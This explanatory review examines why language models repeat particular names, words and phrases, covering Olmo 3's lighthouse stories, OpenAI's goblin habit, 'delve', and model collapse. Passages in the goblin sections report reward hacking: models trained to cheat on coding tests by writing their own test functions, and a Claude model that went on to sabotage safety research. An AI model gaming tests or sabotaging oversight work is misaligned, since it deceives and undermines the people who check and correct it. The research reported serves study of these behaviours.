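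The same program found 78,958 stories in the post-training data. Most of the 11 words were more common in these stories than in the pretraining fiction, and the names were much more common. "Elara", for example, appeared 108 times per million words. But only 3,053 of the stories, or 3.8%, contained any of the 11 words. Those 3,053 stories were fewer than one in a million of all the documents used to train the model.

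| Stage | Stories | Share with a core word |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Preference training | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The counts behind this table add up to 3,010, slightly below the paper's total. The program's errors are a bigger problem, because in a test with equal amounts of fiction and non-fiction, a quarter of the passages it labeled fiction were non-fiction. Some of the 78,958 "stories" may therefore not be stories. For preference training, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers, so their figures don't show whether lighthouse stories were preferred more often than rejected. If they were, preference training would make them more common.

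### How much the model exaggerated

Dividing 88.3% by 3.8% gives a ratio of about 23. However, the first figure combines four models and the second describes the data of only one. Comparing Olmo 3's own stories with its post-training stories, again in rates per million words, avoids this problem:

| | Olmo 3's stories | Post-training stories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 1,958.7 | 10.1 | 194 |
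| keeper | 713.5 | 10.0 | 71 |
| Elara | 6,625.5 | 108 | 61 |
| Elias | 893.2 | 52.7 | 17 |
| Mara | 84.8 | 21.7 | 4 |
| conductor | 0.9 | 7.5 | 0.1 |

Olmo 3 amplified "lighthouse" nearly 200-fold and suppressed "conductor", although the two words were about equally common in the data. A word's frequency in the training data therefore does not determine its frequency in the output.

The three names have the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them are wider in the model's stories. Raising the data's rates to a power of about 2.7 would reproduce the ratios between the names fairly well. A low temperature or typicality bias would have this effect. With only three names, the fit could be a coincidence, and the same rule fails for jobs. "Mayor" was the most common of the seven jobs in the post-training stories, but Olmo 3 wrote "keeper" more than twice as often as "mayor".

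Part of the amplification may come from the choice of baseline, as it did with Stable Diffusion and its captions. Much of the fiction in the post-training data is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. People who want a story about a cartoon usually name the cartoon, so the resulting story is unlikely to include Elara. A fairer baseline for an open prompt like "Write a story" would include only training stories that answer similarly open requests, and core words might be far more common in those. Hamilton and Mimno did not make this comparison, but they found lighthouse stories mainly among the generic fiction.

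### Tracing a source and testing a cause

Finding lighthouse stories in the post-training data shows where Olmo 3 could have learned the habit, but not that the model would lose it without them. To test that, researchers would have to remove the stories and retrain the model. Data attribution methods try to estimate the effect of a removal without retraining. They are hard to check because, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out, retraining gives somewhat different results each time.

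The pattern could also come from midtraining, for which Hamilton and Mimno give no separate figures. Or a model could combine habits from many documents that never mention a lighthouse.

Hamilton gives a fuller history in *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (Cole, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media. He believes the style began with GPT-3.5 and spread through WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, 166 of which contain the name Elias. Developers trained models on these conversations and then used those models to write new training data. This would explain why rival companies' models write similar stories. But about three quarters of the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data derive from WildChat, and only 2.6% of those contain a core word, a lower rate than in most of the other sources.

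*The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reviews several proposed origins for particular names. One proposal traces "Dr. Thorne" to a set of science fiction book descriptions that mention him 204 times, and another traces "Elara Voss" to characters in two online games. These texts may well have been in a model's training data, but so were millions of other names, and the proposals don't explain why the model produces these so often.

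A direct experiment shows that a small part of the training data can have a large effect. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data so that they mentioned goblins. For 5% of the prompts in the preference data, they also created new pairs in which the preferred answer mentioned goblins and the rejected one didn't. A Llama model trained on the altered data mentioned goblins in half of its answers to a set of test prompts. (OpenAI's models acquired a similar habit by accident, as the next section describes.)

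Every new preference pair in the goblin experiment rewarded the goblins, while the lighthouse may not have been rewarded so consistently. The experiment shows that a trait can be amplified tenfold, but it doesn't establish that Elias was.

### Did training favour the safest stories?

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that alignment, the part of training meant to make a model helpful and harmless, may have made models more likely to produce stories like the safest ones in their training data. Many of the post-training stories contain adult content, crude humour or copyrighted characters, whereas a story about a lonely lighthouse keeper has none of these. Hamilton and Mimno offer this explanation as speculation and leave testing it to future work.

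The idea could explain why fan fiction disappears, but it doesn't easily explain why lighthouses replace it. Suppose training only removed unsafe stories and kept the rest in their original proportions. For 88.3% of the remaining stories to contain a core word, training would have to remove all but about 400 of the roughly 75,900 stories without one. Surely more than 400 of those are harmless, so something else must favour lighthouses over other harmless subjects.

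The absence of adult content from the model's stories is also weak evidence about safety training, because the prompts were requests only for a story, not for adult content.

Evidence about Olmo's training also counts against part of the suggestion. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values became stronger in Olmo 3 Instruct during supervised fine-tuning but weaker during preference training. Bhalla and colleagues found that a Llama model wrote more questionable fan fiction after training on Olmo 3's preference data. If safety did favour the lighthouse, it more likely did so during supervised fine-tuning than during preference training. However, neither result comes from the model that wrote the lighthouse stories.

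Researchers could test the suggestion directly because Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes Olmo 3's preferred and rejected answers as well as its intermediate versions. They could post-train the base model three times, once with all the data, once without the 3,053 stories, and once without 3,053 other stories of similar length and type. If lighthouses became rare only in the second version, the stories removed from it would be a cause.

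To test whether safety also matters, researchers could invent two characters that are equally rare in the data, such as a ferryman called Corvin and a glassblower called Tamsin. They would put one into 3,000 harmless stories and the other into 3,000 stories with adult content, all written in reply to the same open requests. A second run would swap the characters, in case the model tends to produce one name more often. If alignment favours safe stories, the character from the harmless ones should spread further in both runs, and that advantage should shrink when they leave out the examples that teach the model to refuse unsafe requests. They would need to repeat each run several times to rule out chance.

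Such retraining can work at a realistic scale. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes an unwanted behaviour that appeared in OLMo 2 during preference training. Removing the pairs that seemed most responsible and repeating the preference training reduced the behaviour by 63%.

### What happens when users ban the names

Someone who is tired of the name Elara can tell the model not to use it. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested this and seven other approaches, including giving no instruction about names. They collected 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German from 20 models, counting versions with reasoning or picture input separately. In the main experiment, every story had to include five given objects, which the models received as words or pictures.

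Like Skobelev and colleagues, they use a collision probability, here the chance that two characters picked at random from a collection share a name:

SR = Σ c_i (c_i − 1) / [N (N − 1)]

Here c_i is the number of characters with name i, and N is the total number of named characters. Suppose ten characters include four Elaras, two Leos and four with unique names. The score is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) = 14/90, or about 0.16. If the user bans Elara and Leo and the model responds with three Hemlocks and seven unique names, the score falls to 6/90, or about 0.07. The model repeats names less, but all the remaining repetition comes from a new name, Hemlock.

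To detect such shifts, Mozo Quesada and colleagues split the score in two. One part comes from "known" names, those given to at least 2% of a model's characters when it had no instructions about names. The other part comes from all other names. The table shows averages over 19 models:

| | Known names | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about names | 0.070 | 0.002 |
| Ban on the model's 20 most common names | 0.002 | 0.014 |
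| A reviewing program asks for changes to overused names | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| The model suggests sets of names and a program rejects common ones | 0.000 | 0.004 |

The ban nearly eliminated repetition of the old names but increased repetition of others sevenfold. Gemma 3 replaced 68 characters called Tiber with 44 called Hemlock. Total repetition still fell by more than three quarters, from about 0.072 to 0.016 on Mozo Quesada and colleagues' own measure, which contradicts their conclusion that bans only shift repetition to other names.

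Banning some names would make the others more common even if the relative odds of the remaining names stayed the same. If the banned names had belonged to 70% of the characters, every other name would become more than three times as common.

Llama 3.3 70B, which the averages exclude, reacted much more strongly. It rarely named its characters until it received a list of forbidden names. Its next 200 or so stories contained about 78 characters named Zorvath and 73 named Zephyrine, and its score rose from 0.028 to 0.081. The list may have prompted the model to name its characters.

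Bans also made names less realistic. In English stories, the share of characters whose first names appear in US records fell from 52% to 20%. A vague request to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect on repetition.

The most effective method had the model write a story with blanks for the names and then suggest five sets of names with a probability for each, as in Verbalized Sampling. A program kept count of the names and rejected any set containing one that had become too common, including new favourites. This reduced the score by 95% on average, and 44% of the names in English stories were real. Without the count, the blanks and multiple suggestions still reduced the score by 89%. The method used about 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request.

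Default names also change between versions of a model. Brzozowski and Chung asked each of nine Claude versions 30 times for a short biography of an invented expert. The name Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, but in only 6% from Sonnet 4.6. Elena Rodriguez, a common name in earlier answers, had disappeared by late 2025. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline to deliberate suppression by Anthropic, but they had no information about how Anthropic trained the models, and new training data could have the same effect.

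Changing the characters' names does little to make the plots more varied. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that when they stopped supplying the five objects, the stories became more alike whatever the characters were called.

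## Goblins in OpenAI's models

Hamilton and Mimno could search Olmo 3's training data for lighthouses, but they could not tell whether training had rewarded mentions of them. A company investigating its own model can also examine the rewards. OpenAI did so after its models began often using goblins in their metaphors, and it reported its findings in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

### How OpenAI found the cause

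In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not alarm the company at the time.

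The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that most mentions of goblins were in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. That choice added a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's messages, with instructions to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained 33.3% of the mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as common in Nerdy answers as in the rest.

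This concentration doesn't show that training was responsible, because the prompt included an instruction to use playful language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

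OpenAI then tracked the two words through training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. For example, if they doubled from 4% to 8% of answers with the prompt, they might have doubled from 0.05% to 0.1% of answers without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to other answers. Equal proportional growth doesn't change the ratio between the two rates, so the 78-fold gap probably came from the prompt, its users or earlier training.

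### The feedback loop

The reward applied only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, but the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the reward could also make mentions of goblins more likely in other answers.

OpenAI also describes a loop that can carry a habit into later training. The model is rewarded for a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain goblins, so it mentions goblins more often in its rollouts (the answers it writes during training). OpenAI then uses some of these rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model that learns to imitate them becomes even more likely to mention goblins.

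Once the answers are reused for fine-tuning, the reward's effect is no longer limited to the setting where it originally applied, because the model learns to treat a goblin in an ordinary example as part of the right answer, even if no reward favoured it there. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

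### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured these mentions and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt.

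OpenAI's employees noticed the habit when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added a line to the developer prompt, the instructions Codex gives the model. The line banned any mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported that the instructions were in a public file on GitHub. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), people found the ban before OpenAI explained it.

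A developer prompt can suppress a habit quickly and without new training, but only in products that include the prompt. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins in its instructions, for users who want the goblin references.

An instruction may also only partly suppress a trained habit. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests. It then accepted all of them when it had no system prompt, and 26.2% when instructed to refuse in a system prompt. Before the fine-tuning, it had accepted none, with or without that instruction.

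### What OpenAI's evidence establishes

The data on ChatGPT's responses are good evidence that the goblins were concentrated in Nerdy answers. The evidence about the reward is less complete. Creature answers scored higher in 76.2% of datasets, but this figure doesn't show how much higher. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets either, though the smallest number that can produce this percentage is 21, with creature answers scoring higher in 16. If each dataset were independent and either result were equally likely, creature answers would score higher in at least 16 of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though datasets from one training run may not be independent. Even a small difference in score could have mattered, because the effect of reward is exponential.

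The comparison also can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the style around it. Answers that mention goblins may have been more playful in general, and the reward may have favoured them for that. This is consistent with OpenAI's feedback loop, which begins with a reward for playful style. To test the word itself, OpenAI could replace "goblin" with "problem" or "badger" in otherwise identical answers and score them again.

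The parallel rise with and without the prompt fits OpenAI's explanation, but another reward or a change in the data could have raised both rates together. Training two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, would be a stronger test, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. Outsiders can't run it because they don't have the training data or the reward. OpenAI's account also ends with GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show whether filtering the data worked.

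OpenAI also explains how goblins spread but not why they became a mark of playfulness. Dragons, wizards or puns would also have suited a nerdy mentor. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already writes, so GPT-5.1 or an earlier model must have produced some goblins first. OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. A small early preference could have grown, because training has more chances to reinforce an answer that appears more often. In that case, the choice of creature may have been partly an accident.

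### Teaching goblins to smaller models

In a test outside OpenAI, Zhao and colleagues studied how such a habit spreads, using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on answers that always included the word "goblin". Every example in a training run had the same system prompt, and they then tested the model with that prompt and with others. The table shows the percentage of answers that mentioned goblins after training with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

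| | Same prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, with a penalty | 61.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with a penalty | 64.0 | 6.1 |

The habit spread widely from this generic prompt. But when the training prompt described a playful mentor, much as OpenAI's did, the habit stayed mostly under that prompt, where it was 61.9 percentage points more common than under the others.

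Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training with a prompt close to that default changes the shared persona, while training with an unusual prompt has a more local effect. They measured closeness by comparing the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under the default one. Across 15 prompts and four behaviours, prompts further from the default tended to show a wider gap, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

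On this evidence, fine-tuning with the Nerdy prompt alone would probably not have spread goblins through ChatGPT, but earlier training could have made the difference. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit without a system prompt, then trained it again with one of three other prompts. The average gap fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. That is close to what OpenAI's loop would produce once goblins had entered the ordinary fine-tuning data. Part of the fall is expected because the first round had already taught the model to mention goblins everywhere.

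Reinforcement learning may also spread habits more easily. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for passing programming tests that it could cheat by writing its own test function. After training with a system prompt about programming, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers with that prompt and in 53.6% with a prompt that forbade cheating. But in their fine-tuning experiments, cheating had also spread more widely than goblins, so the type of habit may matter as much as the type of training.

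The penalty in the table is a KL penalty like the one in the first section, but it applies only to answers under the default prompt. The model can still learn to mention goblins under one prompt, but it is penalized if they appear in its default answers. In the programming experiment, a similar penalty reduced cheating to at most 0.2% and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

### Habits at other laboratories

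Anthropic reported a more serious case of a trained behaviour spreading. When it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also began to sabotage safety research. Anthropic explains this with its persona selection model, in which post-training refines one Assistant character out of the many human-like characters a model learns in pretraining. Training on one task can then change the character that appears in all the others. This explanation resembles the shared persona that Zhao and colleagues propose, but it doesn't explain why a particular word should spread.

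Claude has verbal habits of its own. DPA's *Anthropic explains Claude's 'go to bed' messages as quirky AI trait* (2026) reports that Claude had been telling users to get some sleep after long conversations, and that Anthropic described this as a quirk, not a built-in feature. Anthropic has also used system prompts to control such habits, including one change, described in an engineering report, that was meant to make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy.

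Another such change seems to have had little effect. Hillebrandt, a user who wrote about Claude online, says that Anthropic used the system prompt to tell the model to avoid words like "genuinely" and "honestly", but that it kept using them constantly. Hillebrandt suspects the cause is the constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's values, because it uses the word "honesty" 34 times, but calls this theory "not-very-fleshed-out".

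### The rise of "delve"

The best-measured verbal habit of chatbots, overusing words such as "delves", predates the goblins in OpenAI's models. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) tracked words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of abstracts that would contain it in 2024. The actual share was 28 times the prediction for "delves", 13.8 times for "underscores" and 10.7 times for "showcasing".

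Kobak and colleagues found 454 words whose use rose unusually sharply in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, when the pandemic brought words like "remdesivir" into many papers. Almost all the pandemic words concerned the subject of the research, but 379 of the 2024 words concerned style. From these words, they estimate that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

Most abstracts in the sample may have been written without a chatbot's help, so the habit must be stronger in those that had help than in the sample as a whole. If chatbots had processed 13.5% of the abstracts and the rest had followed the old trend, "delves" would have appeared in the processed abstracts about 200 times as often as predicted. If the share was 30%, it would have appeared about 90 times as often.

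Some authors may have picked up the words without using a chatbot, and Kobak and colleagues can't distinguish them from authors who used one. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites evidence that words such as "delve" and "meticulous" also suddenly became more common in podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release.

### Testing whether human feedback caused it

These increases are measured against earlier human writing, so they don't show which stage of training produced the habit. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) found that 21 words ChatGPT overuses were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing. They also found no support for a popular theory that the words came from the varieties of English, such as Nigerian English, spoken by the people who rated answers. However, most of their samples of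 these varieties contained only about a million words, too few to measure rare words well.

They then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. The result was inconclusive, though participants tended to dislike abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with chatbots.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, improved the test by having both the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 51.4 times in the instruction-trained model's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Pretraining alone therefore did not produce the higher rates.

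To test human preferences, the researchers made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. In each pair, one version used many of the words that instruction training had made more common, and the other used few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the version with more of these words.

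Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and pairs, but it tests whether the share is above zero when it should test against 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 2.4-point preference is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split and could easily be chance.

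If the preference is real, its effect depends on β, which sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. In the usual mathematical model of preferences, a 52.4/47.6 split corresponds to a reward difference of log(52.4/47.6), or about 0.10. Ideal training would then multiply the odds of the preferred text by 2.6 if β is 0.1, and by about 15,000 if β is 0.01.

The experiment provides little evidence about "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every text containing the word. They also assume that supervised fine-tuning did not cause the overuse, although the instruction-trained Llama had gone through that stage too.

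### "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) suggests that supervised fine-tuning can contribute to another well-known habit, the phrase "not X, but Y". The study counted the Mandarin equivalent in answers from five commercial models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and found that the models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. A language model then judged whether the context called for a correction. It classed 52.8% of 307 uses by the models as correct but unneeded, compared with 33.3% of only 33 uses by people.

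The phrase was more common after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model in all five families of open models that Peng and colleagues tested. In the two families with a separate preference-trained version, it was more common still in that version. The preferred answers in both families' training data were also more likely to contain the phrase than the rejected ones, by 14.7% for Tülu 3 and 26.5% for OLMo 2.

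Peng and colleagues tested the preference more directly than OpenAI did, by editing answers and scoring both versions. They changed "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X", keeping the content the same. Where the context did not call for the construction, three of five reward models preferred the original in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth preferred it less strongly, and the fifth preferred the edited version.

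These results can't fully explain the commercial models' habit. Ten of the 12 open versions used the phrase less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, below the human rate of 0.94, while the commercial models ranged from 2.4 to 8.7. Post-training moved most of the open models towards the human rate, but they didn't reach it. Something else in the commercial models' training must have pushed them so far above it, perhaps more preference training or more text written by other chatbots.

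## Models trained on the outputs of models

References to goblins spread in OpenAI's models partly because the company reused its model's answers as training examples. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, either deliberately or by collecting it from the web. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes the resulting training data as a mixture of real data and outputs from several earlier generations of models. A small distortion in one model's outputs enters the next model's training data and can grow with each generation.

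### How copying loses a rare trait

Suppose 5% of a model's stories have a narrator over 80, and the next model learns only from a random sample of those stories. The chance that a sample of n stories contains no such narrator is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 36% for 20 stories and 0.6% for 100. A model that copies the rates in its data can't bring the trait back once it is gone.

If the trait survives, its share of the sample will usually be a little above or below 5%, and the next round starts from that new share. The average share over many runs of this process stays at 5%, so random sampling doesn't give the majority an advantage in any single round. But the share can settle permanently only at 0% or 100%. For the average to stay at 5%, the trait must vanish in 95% of the runs and take over completely in the other 5%.

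Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that even if every model copies its data perfectly, repeated sampling eventually leaves only copies of a single item. They call the loss of the original distribution over successive models "model collapse". (Mode collapse is a different problem, which can happen within one model's training.) In early model collapse, rare content disappears. In late model collapse, the outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and usually vary much less.

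Variety disappears faster when the sample is smaller. The chance that two randomly chosen stories differ in the trait shrinks on average by a fraction 1/n per round, where n is the number of stories in the sample. It halves after about 69 rounds with 100 stories per round, and after about 690,000 rounds with a million. In large training sets, random sampling therefore mainly threatens content so rare that a sample contains it about once or not at all.

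Systematic distortions change a trait's share much faster. Suppose a single token determines the trait and each model generates its successor's training data at a temperature of 0.9. The formula in the first section gives the trait a share of 3.7% after one round, 0.7% after five and 0.02% after ten, regardless of sample size.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The fine-tuned model generated a replacement for the whole data set, the next model was trained on that replacement, and so on. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty per token, on the original test text. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original data. When every round included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly, although those models also trained for ten passes instead of five.

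The generated text became more typical with each generation of models, but it also came to include passages that the first model would hardly ever have written. Collapse can therefore add errors as well as remove variety. Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which probably contributed to the narrowing because it looks for highly probable continuations and so favours typical text, much as a low temperature does.

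### Keeping the original data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proposes accumulating data, so that each round adds synthetic examples to the original ones instead of replacing them. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that several studies found this mitigates collapse.

Accumulating data limits the error because each new batch is a smaller share of the data than the one before. The tenth batch makes up a tenth of the data, so its sampling error shifts the average by a tenth as much as it would if the batch were used alone, and the squared error is a hundredth as large. Over all rounds, the squared errors add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … ≈ 1.64 times that of the original sample. When each batch replaces the last, every round adds its full sampling error.

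Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, quote an exact result for data that follow a bell curve. If every round adds n examples, the expected variance settles at

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

times its original value. For n = 100, that is 98.4%. Under replacement, the variance goes to zero.

*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. This can be true even though accumulation keeps a model from drifting ever further from the original data, because the model may still be worse than one trained on the same amount of human text.

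### The fairness-collapse experiment

Neither argument covers social bias. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested what happens to it in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They trained the model on 27,752 short biographies written by people, with equal numbers from each of 28 occupations. Each biography is labeled with its subject's occupation and gender, and many occupations are heavily skewed toward one gender. For example, about 91% of the nurses in the test set are women.

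The trained model then wrote new biographies in one of two ways. In the "seeded" method, it received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, so about half of each text was still human-written. In the "few-shot" method, it received three real biographies and wrote a new one for a given occupation. Both methods used a temperature of 0.9.

Proskurina and colleagues trained models on these texts for five rounds, with the latest model writing new texts each time. The "recursive" version continued training from the latest model. The "iterative" version restarted each round from the same earlier model, so the distortion could build up only through the text. A control group kept training on the human biographies.

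Their main test gives the model a biography and two occupations to choose from, such as nurse and physician. For each occupation c, they subtract the accuracy for women from the accuracy for men. They then combine the 28 differences into one gap:

gap = √[ (1/28) Σ_c (accuracy for men_c − accuracy for women_c)² ]

They also tracked perplexity and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table compares all the groups after four further rounds, the last point with figures for the control. The gap is in percentage points.

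| | Gender gap | Occupation accuracy | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the further rounds | 13.2 | 80.1% | 42.1% | 16.1 |
| Human biographies only | 12.6 | 74.3% | 34.6% | 12.0 |
| Seeded, recursive | 20.4 | 81.9% | 33.8% | 11.5 |
| Few-shot, recursive | 13.9 | 76.5% | 26.9% | 11.5 |
| Seeded, iterative | 18.3 | 78.5% | 39.3% | 16.0 |
| Few-shot, iterative | 19.7 | 83.4% | 39.4% | 14.5 |

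The gender gap is the most convincing result because of the control. The gap never rose above its starting value with human text, but grew by at least five points in three of the four synthetic versions. In the fourth, few-shot recursive training, it peaked at 18.8 in the second round and was back to 13.5 by the fifth. That was hardly a recovery, since MMLU accuracy had fallen to 24.6%, about the level of guessing among four options, and a model can lose its gender gap by giving everyone the same answer.

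Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness worsens before general ability does. The first-round results support this conclusion, since the gap grew by 2.7 to 4.3 points in all four versions while MMLU fell by at most 1.6. The later decline in MMLU probably came mostly from repeated training on a narrow subject, because it was almost as large with human biographies as with seeded recursive training.

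The falling perplexity also does not show that the models were working well. Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training data, and a model can easily predict its own text. When Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity on the original human text, it rose.

Other measures of bias gave mixed results. On SoFA, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different genders, the bias score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 over five rounds of seeded recursive training and rose less in the other versions. On CrowS-Pairs, which pairs stereotyped sentences with altered versions, the model's preference for the stereotype showed no steady trend, starting at 57.8% and ending between 55.6% and 61.6%. Proskurina and colleagues report no control for these two tests. The difference between the probabilities the model assigns to men's and women's biographies grew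 almost as much with human text as with synthetic text.

The size of the overall gap doesn't show whether stereotypes caused it, but the results for individual occupations help. After five rounds of seeded recursive training, the model recognised male nurses 42.8 points less often than female ones, up from 8.8, with "physician" as the wrong option. It recognised female attorneys 49.0 points less often than male ones, up from 20.5, with "paralegal" as the wrong option. For surgeons, however, a gap of 4.4 points in favour of men disappeared. The gap for fashion and art models changed direction between rounds, from 21.4 points in favour of women to 23.6 in favour of men. None of these figures has a margin of error, so the rise in the overall gap is more reliable than the changes in any one occupation.

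### Filtering against a narrow reference

Proskurina and colleagues used the generated biographies without filtering them. Developers usually discard poor examples, and many researchers recommend this as a protection against collapse. Qiao and colleagues show that filtering can instead promote collapse when the filter compares outputs with too narrow a set of real data. For instance, a hospital that treats few children might reject realistic synthetic records of children because they look unlike its own records.

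Keeping the old data limits random errors because they partly cancel out, but it only slows the effect of a biased filter, which pushes in the same direction every round. Suppose a trait starts at 5% of the data and examples with the trait pass the filter half as often as others. If each round's output replaces the last, the trait's share falls to about 0.16% after five rounds. If the output is added to the old data, the share falls only to 2.3% after five rounds, but it keeps falling, to about 0.6% after 100.

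Qiao and colleagues prove a similar result for normally distributed data. If every round keeps only the examples closest to a fixed target, the variance goes to zero even when all earlier data remain. In that case, the variance declines as a power of the number of rounds, quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

They also simulated data with clusters of unequal size. The table shows the smallest cluster's share after 200 rounds.

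| | 100 examples per round | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulate | 27.9% | 21.2% | 24.3% |
| Accumulate and filter | 16.5% | 16.9% | 15.9% |
| Replace | 0% | 10.9% | 20.5% |
| Replace and filter | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |

Larger samples protected the small cluster when there was no filter, as the example of the elderly narrator suggests. With a filter, they hardly helped. The cluster shrank but survived when the data accumulated, and disappeared or nearly so when the data was replaced. Even when the cluster survived, the filtered data lost most of its variety. Across four kinds of simulated data, the overall spread stayed within about 6% of its original value under accumulation alone, but fell to between 1% and 14% of that value with the filter. These clusters are groups of numbers, so the simulation isn't direct evidence about social minorities.

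Image experiments showed the same tendency. Qiao and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and repeatedly kept the generated pictures closest to the average real airplane. The other nine classes quickly became less common. In a less extreme test, ten parties each held a skewed part of the real pictures as a reference. Two of three common filters then gave worse pictures than random selection (their distances from the real data were 115 and 116, compared with 106 for random selection). All three filters did better than random selection on pictures of faces, which have much in common whichever reference is used.

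The first generator in these tests was trained on real pictures, but those pictures were never added to the accumulated pool, so the tests lack the protection that Gerstgrasser and colleagues recommend. Qiao and colleagues' remedy is to build a shared reference from all ten parties without exchanging their raw pictures. The better version of this method reduced the distance on CIFAR-10 to 71.

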